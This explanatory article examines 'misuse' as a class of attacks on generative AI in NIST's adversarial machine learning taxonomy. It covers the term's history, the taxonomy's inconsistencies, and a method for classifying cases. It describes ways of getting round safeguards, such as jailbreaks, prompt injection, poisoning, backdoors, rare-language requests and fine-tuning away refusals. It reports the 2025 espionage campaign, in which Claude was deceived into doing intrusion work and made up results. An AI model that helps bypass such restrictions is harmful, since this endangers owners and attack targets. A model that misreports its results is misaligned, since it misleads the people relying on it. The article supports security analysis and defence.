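# Misuse as a class of attacks on generative AI

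## Generative models, the restrictions on them and the people who attack them

In artificial intelligence (AI) security, misuse is the class of attacks in which someone deliberately gets round the technical restrictions that an AI system's owner has set on its use. Examples include talking a chatbot into writing something its developer trained it to refuse, and downloading a model and training it further until it stops refusing. The definition comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, lists misuse alongside three older classes: attacks on availability, integrity and privacy.

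Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the way AI systems learn from data. It does not cover mistakes that no attacker caused, or break-ins to the server on which a model runs, which Vassilev and colleagues leave to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies. *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025), a set of slides about the NIST work, separates inherent risks, such as invented facts and flawed code, from adversarial ones, which require a deliberate act by someone with a motive.

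The taxonomy has one part for predictive AI, which sorts or scores things (as a spam filter does), and another for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Misuse appears only in the generative part. A spam filter does one job, which its owner has little reason to restrict, but a large generative model can do thousands of things, including some that its owner does not want people to request.

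### How developers build a language model

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. Developers make the model useful in several stages.

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the model, much of it from the public internet, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions or refuse to answer them. Nobody chooses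 each thing the model learns, so if the text explains both how to sort a list and how to write malicious software, the model can learn both.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model still learns to predict the next token, but it trains on a small, carefully made collection of ideal answers to requests. For safety, developers add examples that answer a harmful request with a refusal or a harmless substitute. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) describes this practice as a common defence.

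The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Vassilev and colleagues illustrate with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. People compare alternative answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developer uses these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will like. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters towards higher scores. If people prefer a refusal to a harmful answer, the refusal earns the higher score. Developers now often add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the score depends on whether mathematics or code is correct. This training is meant to make the model more capable, so it does little to restrain the model.

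The order of these stages explains why a model can retain a capability that it refuses to use. The model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training. It learns to refuse afterwards, from far less data, through training that makes one kind of answer more probable than another. This training need not remove the underlying knowledge, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can target fine-tuning and RLHF to recover what those methods suppressed. Safety training also covers a narrower range of inputs than pre-training does, so a request in an unusual form can be intelligible to the model without resembling anything it learned to refuse.

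Developers also cannot simply look inside a model to check what it has learned. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) examined how refusals work internally after three kinds of training. These were supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written reasoning that justifies each safety decision, and preference optimisation, which trains on preferred and rejected answers. They applied each method to three open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and change) with eight or nine billion parameters. They wanted refusals that did not depend on a few fragile components, did not reduce general ability, and could be corrected with small edits. No method met all three criteria. The models were small by current standards,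 so the result is better evidence about the methods than about any leading commercial product.

Developers can try to remove the capability itself. One way is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, though Vassilev and colleagues note that this may make the model worse at generalising and at recognising harmful content. Another is "unlearning", further training that aims to erase particular knowledge, but attackers have extracted supposedly unlearned data from models.

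### Where a restriction can sit

A model is different from a system, and an owner can restrict either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines models with a chat interface, web access and other software. The system owner may be the company that trained the model or a deployer, meaning another company that has built a product on the model.

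Trained refusals are stored in the model's parameters, so every copy of the model includes them. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* reports that models block over 95% of unsafe prompts on some benchmarks after safety fine-tuning. Those benchmarks are fixed sets of prompts, and an attacker can try others. The same training also causes false refusals, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it looks like a harmful one.

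A system prompt consists of instructions in ordinary language that the developer or deployer places before the user's input. It might tell the model to act as a financial assistant, to be concise, or not to discuss certain subjects. Its weakness is that the model receives instructions and data through the same channel, as a single piece of text. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

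A filter is software separate from the model, often a second language model, that checks the user's input or the model's output and blocks what it classifies as harmful. It can catch what the model's refusal training missed, but attackers can target the filter too, and it may fail on the same inputs as the model.

The owner can also limit access through measures such as identity checks, bans for users who break the rules and caps on the number of queries. The largest decision is whether to release the parameters. The owner of an open-weight model cannot recall downloaded copies or monitor how people use them, and the model's safeguards are easier to remove, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

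NIST does not name all of these as technical restrictions. Vassilev and colleagues describe technical restrictions as "defenses applied to the GenAI system" and give two examples, system prompts and RLHF for safety alignment. They introduce the examples with "such as", so the list is open. A filter easily fits the description, but a rule in the terms of service that no mechanism enforces is much harder to include. Elsewhere, the taxonomy lists filters, query limits and user vetting as ways to reduce the risk from hostile prompts.

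### What an attacker wants, controls and knows

Security specialists have long sorted attacks by the system property the attacker wants to violate, which NIST calls the attacker's objective. An availability attack keeps other people from using the system promptly and reliably. An integrity violation makes the system fail at its intended task and produce what the attacker wants, such as a false summary of a document. A privacy compromise gives the attacker information that should stay restricted. Traditional cybersecurity taxonomies tend to use the term "confidentiality", but researchers in adversarial machine learning prefer "privacy" because they use it for theft of the model's parameters as well as exposure of the data behind it. Misuse is the fourth objective in the generative AI part of NIST's taxonomy.

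An objective in this sense is narrower than a motive. If a fraudster and a bored student use the same trick to get the same forbidden text out of a chatbot, they have the same objective, misuse, whatever they do with the text.

What the attacker controls is a separate question. Vassilev and colleagues list four capabilities for generative AI.

| Capability | What the attacker controls | Example |
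|---|---|---|
| Query access | The input to a working system | A subscriber types requests into a chatbot |
| Resource control | Outside material that the model takes in while running | Someone edits a web page that an AI assistant will consult |
| Training data control | Part of the data from which the model learns | Someone buys a lapsed web domain listed in a public training dataset and replaces its pages |
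| Model control | The model's parameters | Someone downloads an open-weight model and trains it further |

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the company's servers, and Vassilev and colleagues count this as model control too. Query access also varies, since some services let users adjust how randomly the model picks tokens, or show them the probabilities behind each choice.

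Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including the model's architecture and parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing beyond the responses to queries. Grey-box attacks fall in between. Knowing a model's parameters does not let an attacker change them in someone else's product, but it can still help. An attacker can use the parameters of an open-weight model to develop a hostile prompt and then try it on a closed product that accepts only queries, where it sometimes works too.

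It is useful to distinguish an attacker's objective from their capability because the same capability can serve different objectives. Suppose a stranger sends a company an email containing hidden instructions for the AI assistant that reads its incoming mail. The stranger's only capability is resource control. If the instructions cause the assistant to forward private messages, the objective is a privacy compromise. If they cause it to misreport what a message contains, the objective is an integrity violation, and if they set it a task so long that it stops responding, the attack is on availability. For this reason, the NIST taxonomy lists some techniques several times, under different objectives. Conversely, someone whose objective is misuse may pursue it by typing a prompt, tampering with training data or retraining the model.

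### The basic types of attack

A jailbreak is a prompt, or series of prompts, by which a system's own user gets round restrictions on its output.

In a direct prompt injection, the user types instructions that override those of a more trusted party, typically the instructions in the system prompt. Many attacks are both jailbreaks and direct prompt injections, because "jailbreak" refers to a prompt's purpose and "injection" to how it works. If a user overrides the system prompt only to make the model reveal that prompt, the attack is a direct prompt injection, but its objective is to compromise privacy.

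In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the user is often the victim.

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to change how the trained model behaves. In model poisoning, the attacker directly interferes with the parameters or the training process, for example by tampering with a model and offering it to other developers to build on.

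A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that appears only in response to a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase. Attackers can install one through data poisoning or model poisoning. In some cases the trigger works as a jailbreak for any request.

Fine-tuning circumvention is further training of a model to remove its refusals or other built-in safety behaviour. Like model poisoning, it requires model control. A poisoner usually intends other people to use the altered model, but someone who removes refusals may well keep it for private use.

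### What people use a taxonomy for

The most basic use of an index of attacks is to give people shared names for them. Vassilev and colleagues found notable differences in terminology between the communities that work on AI security, and their index gives each entry an identifier, such as NISTAML.04 for misuse and NISTAML.018 for prompt injection. Vassilev's slides list university courses and compliance-checking software among the things such an index makes easier. The names are still changing. NIST (2026) released a draft successor in November that concentrates on agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks, and provides a separate index of attacks on them. The comment period runs until 18 December.

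A taxonomy also helps an owner write a threat model, an account of who might attack a system, what they could control and what they would want. The owner of a chatbot that reads only its users' messages can leave resource control out of the threat model until the chatbot gains web access.

The owner then bases the test plan on the threat model. Each remaining combination of capability and objective needs at least one test and some idea of which defence should hold. In related defensive work, NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) sets out a plan to map attacks and mitigations in the 2025 taxonomy to SP 800-53, the agency's catalogue of security controls, though the outline concerns predictive systems. Passing the tests once gives little assurance, since new attacks keep appearing. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's incompleteness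 reasoning to AI and supports continuous monitoring and updating.

Incident records are also more useful when they have separate fields for the attacker's objective, capability and knowledge. An investigator can then see whether the harmful output began with a user's prompt, a planted web page or a model that someone had altered months earlier. An investigator who reads only "the chatbot was jailbroken" learns roughly what the system produced but very little about how.

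## How "abuse" became "misuse" in the NIST taxonomy

NIST has been revising its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning since 2019. It added the misuse class recently and has already changed the class's name and definition.

### The editions

*A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019) was the original draft, numbered IR 8269. One author worked at NIST and the other four at MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government. NIST took comments until January 2020 and replaced the draft in March 2023 with a new one, numbered AI 100-2.

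The final version of AI 100-2 came out in January 2024. NIST labels it E2023, so people also cite it as the 2023 edition. The fourth objective dates from this edition at the latest. Vassilev and colleagues called it abuse and presented it as "a new category of attacker goal", specific to generative AI. Cisco described the January 2024 edition as focused on predictive AI, with a preliminary treatment of generative AI. Two of the authors worked at Cisco by the time of the next edition.

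The next edition, E2025, came out in March 2025. It kept a fourth objective but renamed it, redefined it and moved much of its contents elsewhere. Two authors had joined the original four: Maia Hamin of the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, and Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute. The most recent text is the November 2026 draft, NIST SP 2400-102.

### What each definition requires

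In the 2024 edition, Vassilev and colleagues wrote that an abuse violation occurs when an attacker "repurposes a GenAI system's intended use to achieve their own objectives". In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues described misuse as an attack in which someone "seeks to deliberately circumvent technical restrictions imposed by the GenAI system's owner". The two definitions share almost no wording, and most of the differences affect which cases belong to the class.

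An attacker can repurpose a system without bypassing a safeguard. If a chatbot has no safeguard against racist material and someone uses it to write racist leaflets, the 2024 definition covers the case. Under the 2025 definition, this is a harmful use of the model but not an attack on it, because there was no safeguard to bypass.

One definition also judges the attacker's conduct by the system's intended use, and the other by its technical restrictions. Intended use is hard to define for a general-purpose model, since the same writing ability produces both sales emails and fraudulent ones. Technical restrictions are easier to identify because an investigator can read the system prompt, look up what a filter blocks or check whether the model normally refuses the request. Even a trained refusal can be tested, though its exact limits may be unclear.

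The 2025 definition has no equivalent of the earlier phrase "to achieve their own objectives", which excluded very little because ordinary users have their own objectives too. It instead includes "deliberately", which excludes users who get past a safeguard by accident, and "owner", which makes the owner's rules the standard.

Harm also has a smaller role in the 2025 edition. The 2024 edition's examples of abuse were all harms: hate speech and discrimination, media that incites violence against particular groups, and text, images or code for cyberattacks. In 2025, harm appears only in an example of a restriction, which stops a system from producing output that could hurt other people. Owners can set restrictions for other reasons. Suppose a shop's assistant has instructions to discuss only the shop's products, and a student gets it to do a chemistry assignment. This meets the definition of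 misuse because the student deliberately got round a technical restriction, even though nobody was harmed.

Vassilev and colleagues cite only one work for the definition, a 2019 article in *IEEE Spectrum* about Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned racist language from Twitter users in 2016. They offer it as a comparison, but it matches the definition only loosely. The article's title describes a bot that absorbed what people told it, and does not mention any restriction they overcame.

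The idea of circumvention was already in the 2024 edition, where Vassilev and colleagues defined the jailbreak in two ways. In the chapter on direct prompt injection, they defined it by its purpose, as a direct prompt injection carried out for abuse. In the glossary, they defined it by what it overcame, the "safety and moderation features" that a model's creators had put in place. The 2025 definition of misuse closely resembles the glossary entry but covers a whole class of attacks rather than a single technique.

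### Where the old contents went

The 2024 edition discussed abuse in the general definition and in the chapters on direct and indirect prompt injection. The longest discussion, in the chapter on indirect prompt injection, listed three broad categories (fraud, malware and manipulation) and then six techniques, several of which overlapped with the categories. The table matches each item with the passage in the 2025 edition closest to it in content.

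| Filed under abuse in 2024 | What it covered | Closest place in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content in general | Hate speech, incitement to violence, large-scale cyberattacks | Misuse, if the attacker gets round a restriction; the definition no longer lists these harms |
| Jailbreaks | Prompts that bypass safeguards to obtain propaganda, sexual content, malware, phishing text and the like | Misuse, again without the list |
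| Fraud | A single sentence on the "dual-use risks" of models that follow instructions well | Integrity, where a hijacked chatbot recommends fraudulent products or services |
| Malware | Malicious links in a model's answers; prompts that themselves behave like malware | Integrity |
| Manipulation | Wrong summaries, disinformation, hidden sources | Integrity |
| Phishing | Scams that models help to write and distribute | Integrity, for sending users to imitation log-in pages |
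| Masquerading | A model that poses as a service provider or vouches for a fraudulent website | Integrity |
| Spreading injections | An email assistant that passes hostile instructions on to other models | Integrity, as "self-propagating injections" |
| Spreading malware | A model that persuades users to visit pages that infect their computers | Integrity |
| Historical distortion | Microsoft's Bing Chat denying that Albert Einstein won a Nobel Prize | Integrity, as output that the attacker specifies |
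| Marginally related context prompting | Biographies with a political slant that tilt a model's answers | No clear counterpart |

Eight of the nine items from the chapter on indirect prompt injection have their nearest match under integrity, and none has its nearest match under misuse. So the authors split the old class rather than just renaming it. They kept the jailbreaks in the fourth objective and moved the attacks that work through planted material out of it.

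Some of that material had already been under integrity. In 2024, Vassilev and colleagues listed wrong summaries of documents, emails and search results twice, as an integrity violation and as manipulation, a kind of abuse. They distinguished the two objectives by writing that integrity attacks interfered with the model's main task, whereas most indirect injections made the model carry out a malicious side task. Corrupting a summary interferes with the main task, so by that test it belonged under integrity, and listing it under abuse as well was hard to justify.

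The 2025 definition of an integrity violation covers both kinds of task. Vassilev and colleagues now include attacks that make an agent perform the attacker's task "instead of (or in addition to)" the one its user requested. An integrity violation also gives attackers the output they want. This is close to the old abuse definition's wording about achieving "their own objectives", so that part of the definition has in effect moved to integrity.

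Dividing the class also separated attacks by victim. A jailbreak defeats the owner's restrictions, while an indirect injection often harms the user. A company that recorded both as "abuse" would have used the same label for customers who attacked its chatbot and customers whom others attacked through it. The separation is incomplete because one part of the 2025 edition still connects indirect injection with misuse, which leaves open whether the class includes it.

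The authors moved material out, but they also added new ways to reach the same objective. The 2024 edition discussed abuse mainly as something people did with prompts. It listed four things an attacker of generative AI might control: training data, queries, outside resources and source code. In 2025, Vassilev and colleagues replaced source code with the model's parameters, and gave fine-tuning to remove refusals as one use of that control. The 2024 edition had noted, in a closing discussion of open models, how easily researchers had turned such models to tasks their developers never intended, but it did not include this kind of fine-tuning among the attacker's capabilities.

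### Why the authors redefined the class

Vassilev and colleagues say they define the class by circumvention because restrictions differ from model to model, but the techniques for getting round them are often the same across models and kinds of misuse. A taxonomy can therefore classify the techniques without specifying which harms a developer wants to prevent.

Suppose a model refuses dangerous requests in English but fails to recognise them in a language that was rare in its safety training. An attacker could use that gap to ask about explosives, fraud or stalking. A taxonomy based on harms would record these as three kinds of attack, even though they all exploit the same weakness and an engineer would have only one fault to repair. It would also need frequent revision, because the list of forbidden subjects varies between companies and changes over time. The 2024 edition ran into this difficulty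 when its account of jailbreaks listed types of prohibited content and then noted that model creators often set such lists themselves.

The word "often" matters, though, because an owner may protect one subject with an extra filter and leave another to the model's trained refusals, so a technique that works on the second can fail on the first. A tester who gets a model to produce insults has not shown that the same prompt would produce instructions for a weapon. Test results therefore need to specify the harm that was tested, even though the name of the class does not.

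In the introduction to the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues also observe that developers have increasingly built technical protections against harmful uses, and that attackers now target these protections. Defeating a trained refusal makes part of a machine learning system fail, so it is more clearly an attack, and a matter for adversarial machine learning, than using a working chatbot for a bad purpose. On this view, the class is about the failure of protections, which gives it a firmer place in a security taxonomy than abuse had.

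None of this explains why the word changed. NIST could have kept "abuse" and given it the new definition. It does not explain its preference for "misuse" where it defines the class, so what follows is inference.

Other work at NIST is the most likely influence on the change. In July 2024 the US AI Safety Institute released a draft of NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which advises developers of powerful general-purpose models on preventing people from using them to cause harm. Vassilev and colleagues cite this guidance when introducing the problem of unwanted and harmful uses, and again when discussing risk management. By 2025, the institute, where one of the new authors worked, was already using the term "misuse". NIST also had a separate document about harms, so the taxonomy could concentrate on attacks. The timing fits, but this evidence is circumstantial.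 Vassilev and colleagues state that all six authors contributed equally, and they don't credit the change to either newcomer.

People close to the project may also have regarded the two words as interchangeable. In describing the 2025 edition, Cisco says that the previous edition added a category called "misuse violations", but that edition used the term "abuse violations". NIST's web page on the series repeats the 2024 edition's list of attacks on generative AI, "evasion, poisoning, privacy, and abuse", but replaces "abuse" with "misuse". Neither page mentions that the definition also changed.

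Only NIST appears to have made this change. OWASP, a software security foundation, organises its list by vulnerability, and MITRE organises its list by attacker tactics, so neither had an abuse objective to rename. The earlier term is still in use. GovCIO Media's *AI Risk Framework Can Help Mitigate Machine-Learning Threats*, a trade press article, repeats the 2024 definition of abuse almost word for word. Anyone who searches for "abuse attacks" may therefore find an account that no longer matches the taxonomy.

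### Other meanings of the two words

Both words had technical meanings long before NIST applied them to generative AI, and several of those meanings involve no attacker at all.

*Humans and Automation* by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley (1997), the standard reference in research on automation, distinguishes use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse means relying on automation too much, as when a pilot stops checking an autopilot that has begun to go wrong. Disuse means neglecting automation that would have helped. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a task without proper regard for the effect on the people doing it. None of these involves trying to defeat a safeguard. An engineer trained in this tradition could read "misuse of a language model" as believing its answers too readily, which is outside NIST's class.

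In intrusion detection, which monitors computers and networks for signs of attack, "misuse detection" means comparing activity with the patterns of known attacks. The alternative, anomaly detection, looks for departures from normal behaviour. "Misuse" here covers nearly any hostile activity that someone has already seen and described, including activity that involves no generative model, such as stealing a password file. A misuse detector could look for known jailbreak prompts, but also for attacks on availability or privacy.

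Software engineers have used "abuse" and "misuse" for almost the same thing. A use case describes how someone uses a system to get something done. In 1999 John McDermott and Chris Fox proposed "abuse cases", which describe harmful interactions with a system, as a way to work out its security requirements. Soon afterwards Guttorm Sindre and Andreas Opdahl developed "misuse cases" for a similar purpose, drawing them alongside ordinary use cases to show which functions an attacker might threaten. Both are planning tools, so a misuse case might describe a thief guessing passwords on a banking website that nobody has built yet.

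Product safety law uses "misuse" more broadly still. Manufacturers have to consider how people will foreseeably misuse a product, for example by standing on a chair to reach a shelf. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 adopts this idea, defining "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems must take such misuse into account when they assess risks. The user may be careless or mistaken, and need not get round any restriction. Because the Act measures use against an intended purpose, its "misuse" is closer to NIST's former "abuse" than to NIST's present "misuse". A company that follows both texts cannot assume that a risk assessment for one will cover the other.

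The most confusing difference is between two NIST documents. In AI 800-1, misuse means deliberately using a model to cause harm, for instance by developing a biological weapon or conducting a cyberattack. This report calls that harmful use, and it can happen whether or not the user bypasses a restriction. If a model without safeguards helps someone plan a cyberattack, that is misuse under AI 800-1 but not under the 2025 taxonomy. Conversely, the case of the student with the chemistry assignment is misuse under the taxonomy but outside the scope of AI 800-1.

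NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a report on handling AI incidents, follows the broader usage. (NIST now writes "SI", for "super intelligence", where it used to write "AI".) The bulletin distinguishes cyberattacks on AI systems from harms that arise from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions, whereas the taxonomy classes misuse as a type of attack on AI systems. NIST sent out the bulletin on 2 November 2026, a week before it released the new draft of the taxonomy.

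Even the 2025 edition uses both meanings. Its full name for the objective is "misuse enablement", which suggests that the attack makes misuse possible and the misuse itself comes afterwards. Vassilev and colleagues also write of "different kinds of misuse" that developers want to prevent, by which they plainly mean harmful uses. The full name is more precise than the short one because it separates the bypass from whatever the attacker does next. But people tend to shorten it, as Vassilev and colleagues do in their diagram, and the distinction is then easy to lose.

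### Inconsistencies in the 2025 edition

Besides the name, the contents of the class differ across the edition's definition, diagram, index, glossary and several of its chapters.

Vassilev and colleagues' diagram of attacks on generative AI is the most inclusive, placing jailbreaks, indirect prompt injection, data poisoning, backdoor poisoning and fine-tuning circumvention around the misuse objective. The index lists only prompt injection under "misuse violations". It lists data poisoning and backdoor poisoning only under other objectives, and does not list fine-tuning circumvention at all.

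The difference matters to anyone who uses NIST's identifiers to label incidents. Someone recording a case in which an attacker fine-tuned a model to stop it from refusing requests can enter NISTAML.04, the code for misuse as a whole, but there is no code for the method. Prompt injection does have a code, NISTAML.018, but because it appears under all four objectives, a record also needs NISTAML.04 to show that the attack was misuse.

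The diagram fits the definition better than the short index entry does. Fine-tuning circumvention clearly gets around a technical restriction, and the definition does not limit the class to prompts. The index entry therefore appears to be incomplete, although the authors do not say so.

Even for prompts, the index label is slightly too narrow. It points to the chapter on direct prompting attacks, a term that covers any attack by a system's main user through queries. A jailbreak that only disguises a forbidden request belongs in that chapter, but it does not fit the label because, unlike a prompt injection, it need not override anyone's instructions.

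The 2025 chapter on indirect prompt injection has a different gap, because it has no heading for misuse even though the diagram links misuse to indirect injection. In 2024, Vassilev and colleagues listed four objectives for such attacks, including abuse. In the corresponding sentence of the 2025 edition, they write "at least three", which leaves room for another, but name only availability, integrity and privacy. The same chapter lists jailbreaking as a technique for third parties who want to violate integrity. According to the glossary, however, a jailbreak is a direct prompting attack, which only the system's main user can carry out.

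Smaller differences affect the definition itself. In the main text, an attacker "seeks" to circumvent a restriction, so a failed attempt appears to count. The glossary describes a circumvention, which suggests success, and leaves out the word "deliberately". The introduction to the diagram refers to restrictions on a system's outputs, whereas the main definition covers restrictions on its use. This could matter for an agent, which may take a forbidden action without producing any forbidden text. The introduction also refers readers to the section on attacks against predictive AI for a full explanation, but that section does not mention misuse.

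Readers outside NIST have not always treated misuse as an objective. In its summary of the 2025 edition, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, names availability, integrity and privacy as the system properties that attackers seek to violate. It lists misuse separately, with prompt injection and supply chain attacks. This misreads the taxonomy, but the mistake is understandable because availability, integrity and privacy are properties that a system can lose, while misuse is something an attacker does. The taxonomy has no name for the property that misuse violates, which is roughly the owner's control over how people use the system.

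"Abuse" also appears among the keywords of the 2025 edition. It was not a keyword in the 2024 edition, so NIST added it in the same edition in which it stopped using the word as the name of the class. The keyword may be there to help people who search for the earlier term, though NIST gives no explanation.

On 3 June 2025, NIST posted a notice of an error on page x of the 2025 edition, by Vassilev and colleagues. NIST did not describe the error but said a future update or revision may correct it. Page x contains the index of attacks on predictive AI and the beginning of the index for generative AI, up to the heading for integrity violations. The misuse entry is on page xi, so an error on page x would not account for its missing attacks. NIST had already corrected the authors' affiliations and the text descriptions of the figures on 1 April 2025.

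### The 2026 draft

The draft of 9 November 2026 continues the AI 100-2 series under a new number. Five of the 2025 edition's six authors remain, including both who joined for that edition, and Hyrum Anderson is no longer listed. The abstract is almost unchanged, with "SI" in place of "AI".

NIST's published descriptions of the draft give little indication of how it treats misuse. The abstract mentions attackers' goals and objectives without naming any, and NIST's bulletin does not list the contents of the draft's indexes, including the new one for agents. The keywords for Vassilev and colleagues' work still include "abuse" and not "misuse". That was also true in 2025, when the class was called misuse throughout, so the keywords are no evidence that the older name is coming back. The wording could also change again after the comment period ends.

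## How to decide whether an attack counts as misuse

NIST has not finished its 2026 draft, so the 2025 definition still applies. It breaks down into four questions, which are best asked in this order.

| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Did someone set out to get round the system's limits, or to cause harm with it? | The case is ordinary use, an accident or a malfunction |
| Had the owner set a technical restriction that covered the request or action? | It may be harmful use, or break the owner's written rules, but it is not misuse |
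| Did the person circumvent that restriction, or try to? | The restriction did not apply, or it failed without the person's help |
| Did the attack violate the owner's limit on use, and not just the interests of a user or third party? | The attack belongs under integrity, privacy or availability |

None of the questions asks whether the attack did any damage.

Someone can try to get round a restriction without malice, as a student does when jailbreaking a chatbot for fun. A nurse whose frank question about overdoses happens to slip past a filter is not trying to get round anything. Investigators can rarely question the user, but they can often tell from the logs what the user was trying to do. A user who meets a refusal, disguises the request and sends it again is working against a restriction. Rewording alone is weaker evidence, because people also rephrase harmless requests after a refusal.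 Adding a truthful explanation is different from disguising a request, because it gives the safeguard more information instead of hiding some.

An attack counts as misuse only if a restriction covered what the person did. If a shop's chatbot has a filter against malicious software but none against fake reviews, a trader who uses it to write fake reviews has not committed misuse. The investigator also needs to know which safeguards were running at the time of the attack, since owners often change them.

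Stealing a password to reach a chatbot belongs to ordinary cybersecurity, like a break-in to the server, because it doesn't exploit anything about the way a model learns from data. This case is harder to classify because a password is a technical restriction on use that the owner imposes, so the definition, read literally, would cover the theft.

Someone who sends the same refused request 50 times, knowing that the model's answers vary, is circumventing the refusal, even though every message looks innocent. Asking openly for something forbidden is not circumvention, nor is sending a plain request that goes through because the owner's filter has crashed.

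An attack that violates both the owner's limit and someone else's interests needs two labels. The taxonomy allows this. Vassilev and colleagues describe one form of indirect prompt injection as "a blend of integrity and privacy attacks".

### Eight cases

The table applies the questions to eight cases. The last two rows cover a single case, in which two versions of the same model received the same request. That case and the espionage campaign both involve Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

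| Case | Set out to? | Restriction? | Circumvented? | What the attack violated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster has a chatbot write routine business emails that no safeguard blocks | Yes | No | – | The victims' interests | Harmful use |
| A thief makes ordinary requests from a stolen chatbot account | Yes | Log-in only | Log-in only | The account holder's and owner's interests | Conventional cybersecurity incident |
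| A user disguises a request to beat a filter and gets only harmless text | Yes | Yes | Yes | The owner's limit | Misuse, of low severity |
| A firm fine-tunes a model on harmless documents and its refusals weaken | No | Yes | By accident | Nothing, as there was no attack | A safety fault |
| A web page hijacks a user's agent and makes it buy unwanted goods | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | The user's interests | Integrity violation, sometimes also misuse |
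| A user jailbreaks an agent to read other people's data | Yes | Yes | Yes | The owner's limit and other people's privacy | Misuse and privacy compromise |
| Spies deceive Claude into helping with break-ins | Yes | Yes | Yes | The owner's limit and the targets' security | Misuse, leading to harmful use |
| A user disguises a request for attack code to get it past Claude Fable 5.2's filters | Yes | Yes | Yes | The owner's limit | Misuse |
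| An approved organisation makes the same request to Claude Mythos 5.2 | Perhaps | No | – | Nothing, unless someone uses the code to cause harm | Ordinary or harmful use |

Whether fine-tuning counts as misuse depends entirely on its purpose. A firm that weakens its model's refusals by accident has not carried out fine-tuning circumvention, however unsafe the model becomes.

When a user jailbreaks an agent to get private data, the attack counts as both misuse and a privacy compromise because it bypasses the owner's restrictions on the agent and exposes the data. If the owner had forgotten to restrict access and the agent had provided the data when asked, the case would be only a privacy compromise.

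### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

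The operators chose the targets. Their software then divided each operation into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and passed them to several instances of Claude. Anthropic had trained Claude extensively to avoid harmful behaviour, so the operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms running defensive tests. Each job also looked legitimate on its own.

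Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. The operators approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes. Claude also made things up, sometimes reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

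The answer to all four questions is yes, but an investigator who classified the campaign one prompt at a time could easily miss the misuse. Scanning a network, for example, is routine for penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. A model might reasonably help with any one of the campaign's tasks. Anthropic wanted Claude to refuse to help with a real attack, but the operators got around that refusal by using a cover story and dividing up the work, a method Anthropic describes as jailbreaking in a shorter account of the campaign. The investigator therefore has to classify the campaign as a whole.

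Anthropic describes the prompts without reproducing them, so outsiders cannot judge how much deception the group needed to get past Claude's trained refusals. This matters more for assessing that safeguard than for classifying the attack, because even a flimsy lie would show that the group was trying to get round it. The group did get past the refusals, but Anthropic's monitoring eventually detected the sustained activity.

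NIST's privacy compromise class covers restricted information that is part of the AI system, such as its training data or the documents it can consult. The spies stole data from the targets' own computers, so the theft does not put the campaign in that class. For the targets, this was a conventional break-in in which the attackers used Claude as a tool.

### One request, two models

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 show how much the restriction matters, because they are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that want Mythos must apply through a verification programme.

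*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable's filters block penetration testing, most biology research and the writing of exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). Older models answer the blocked requests instead, Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Claude Opus 5 for biology.

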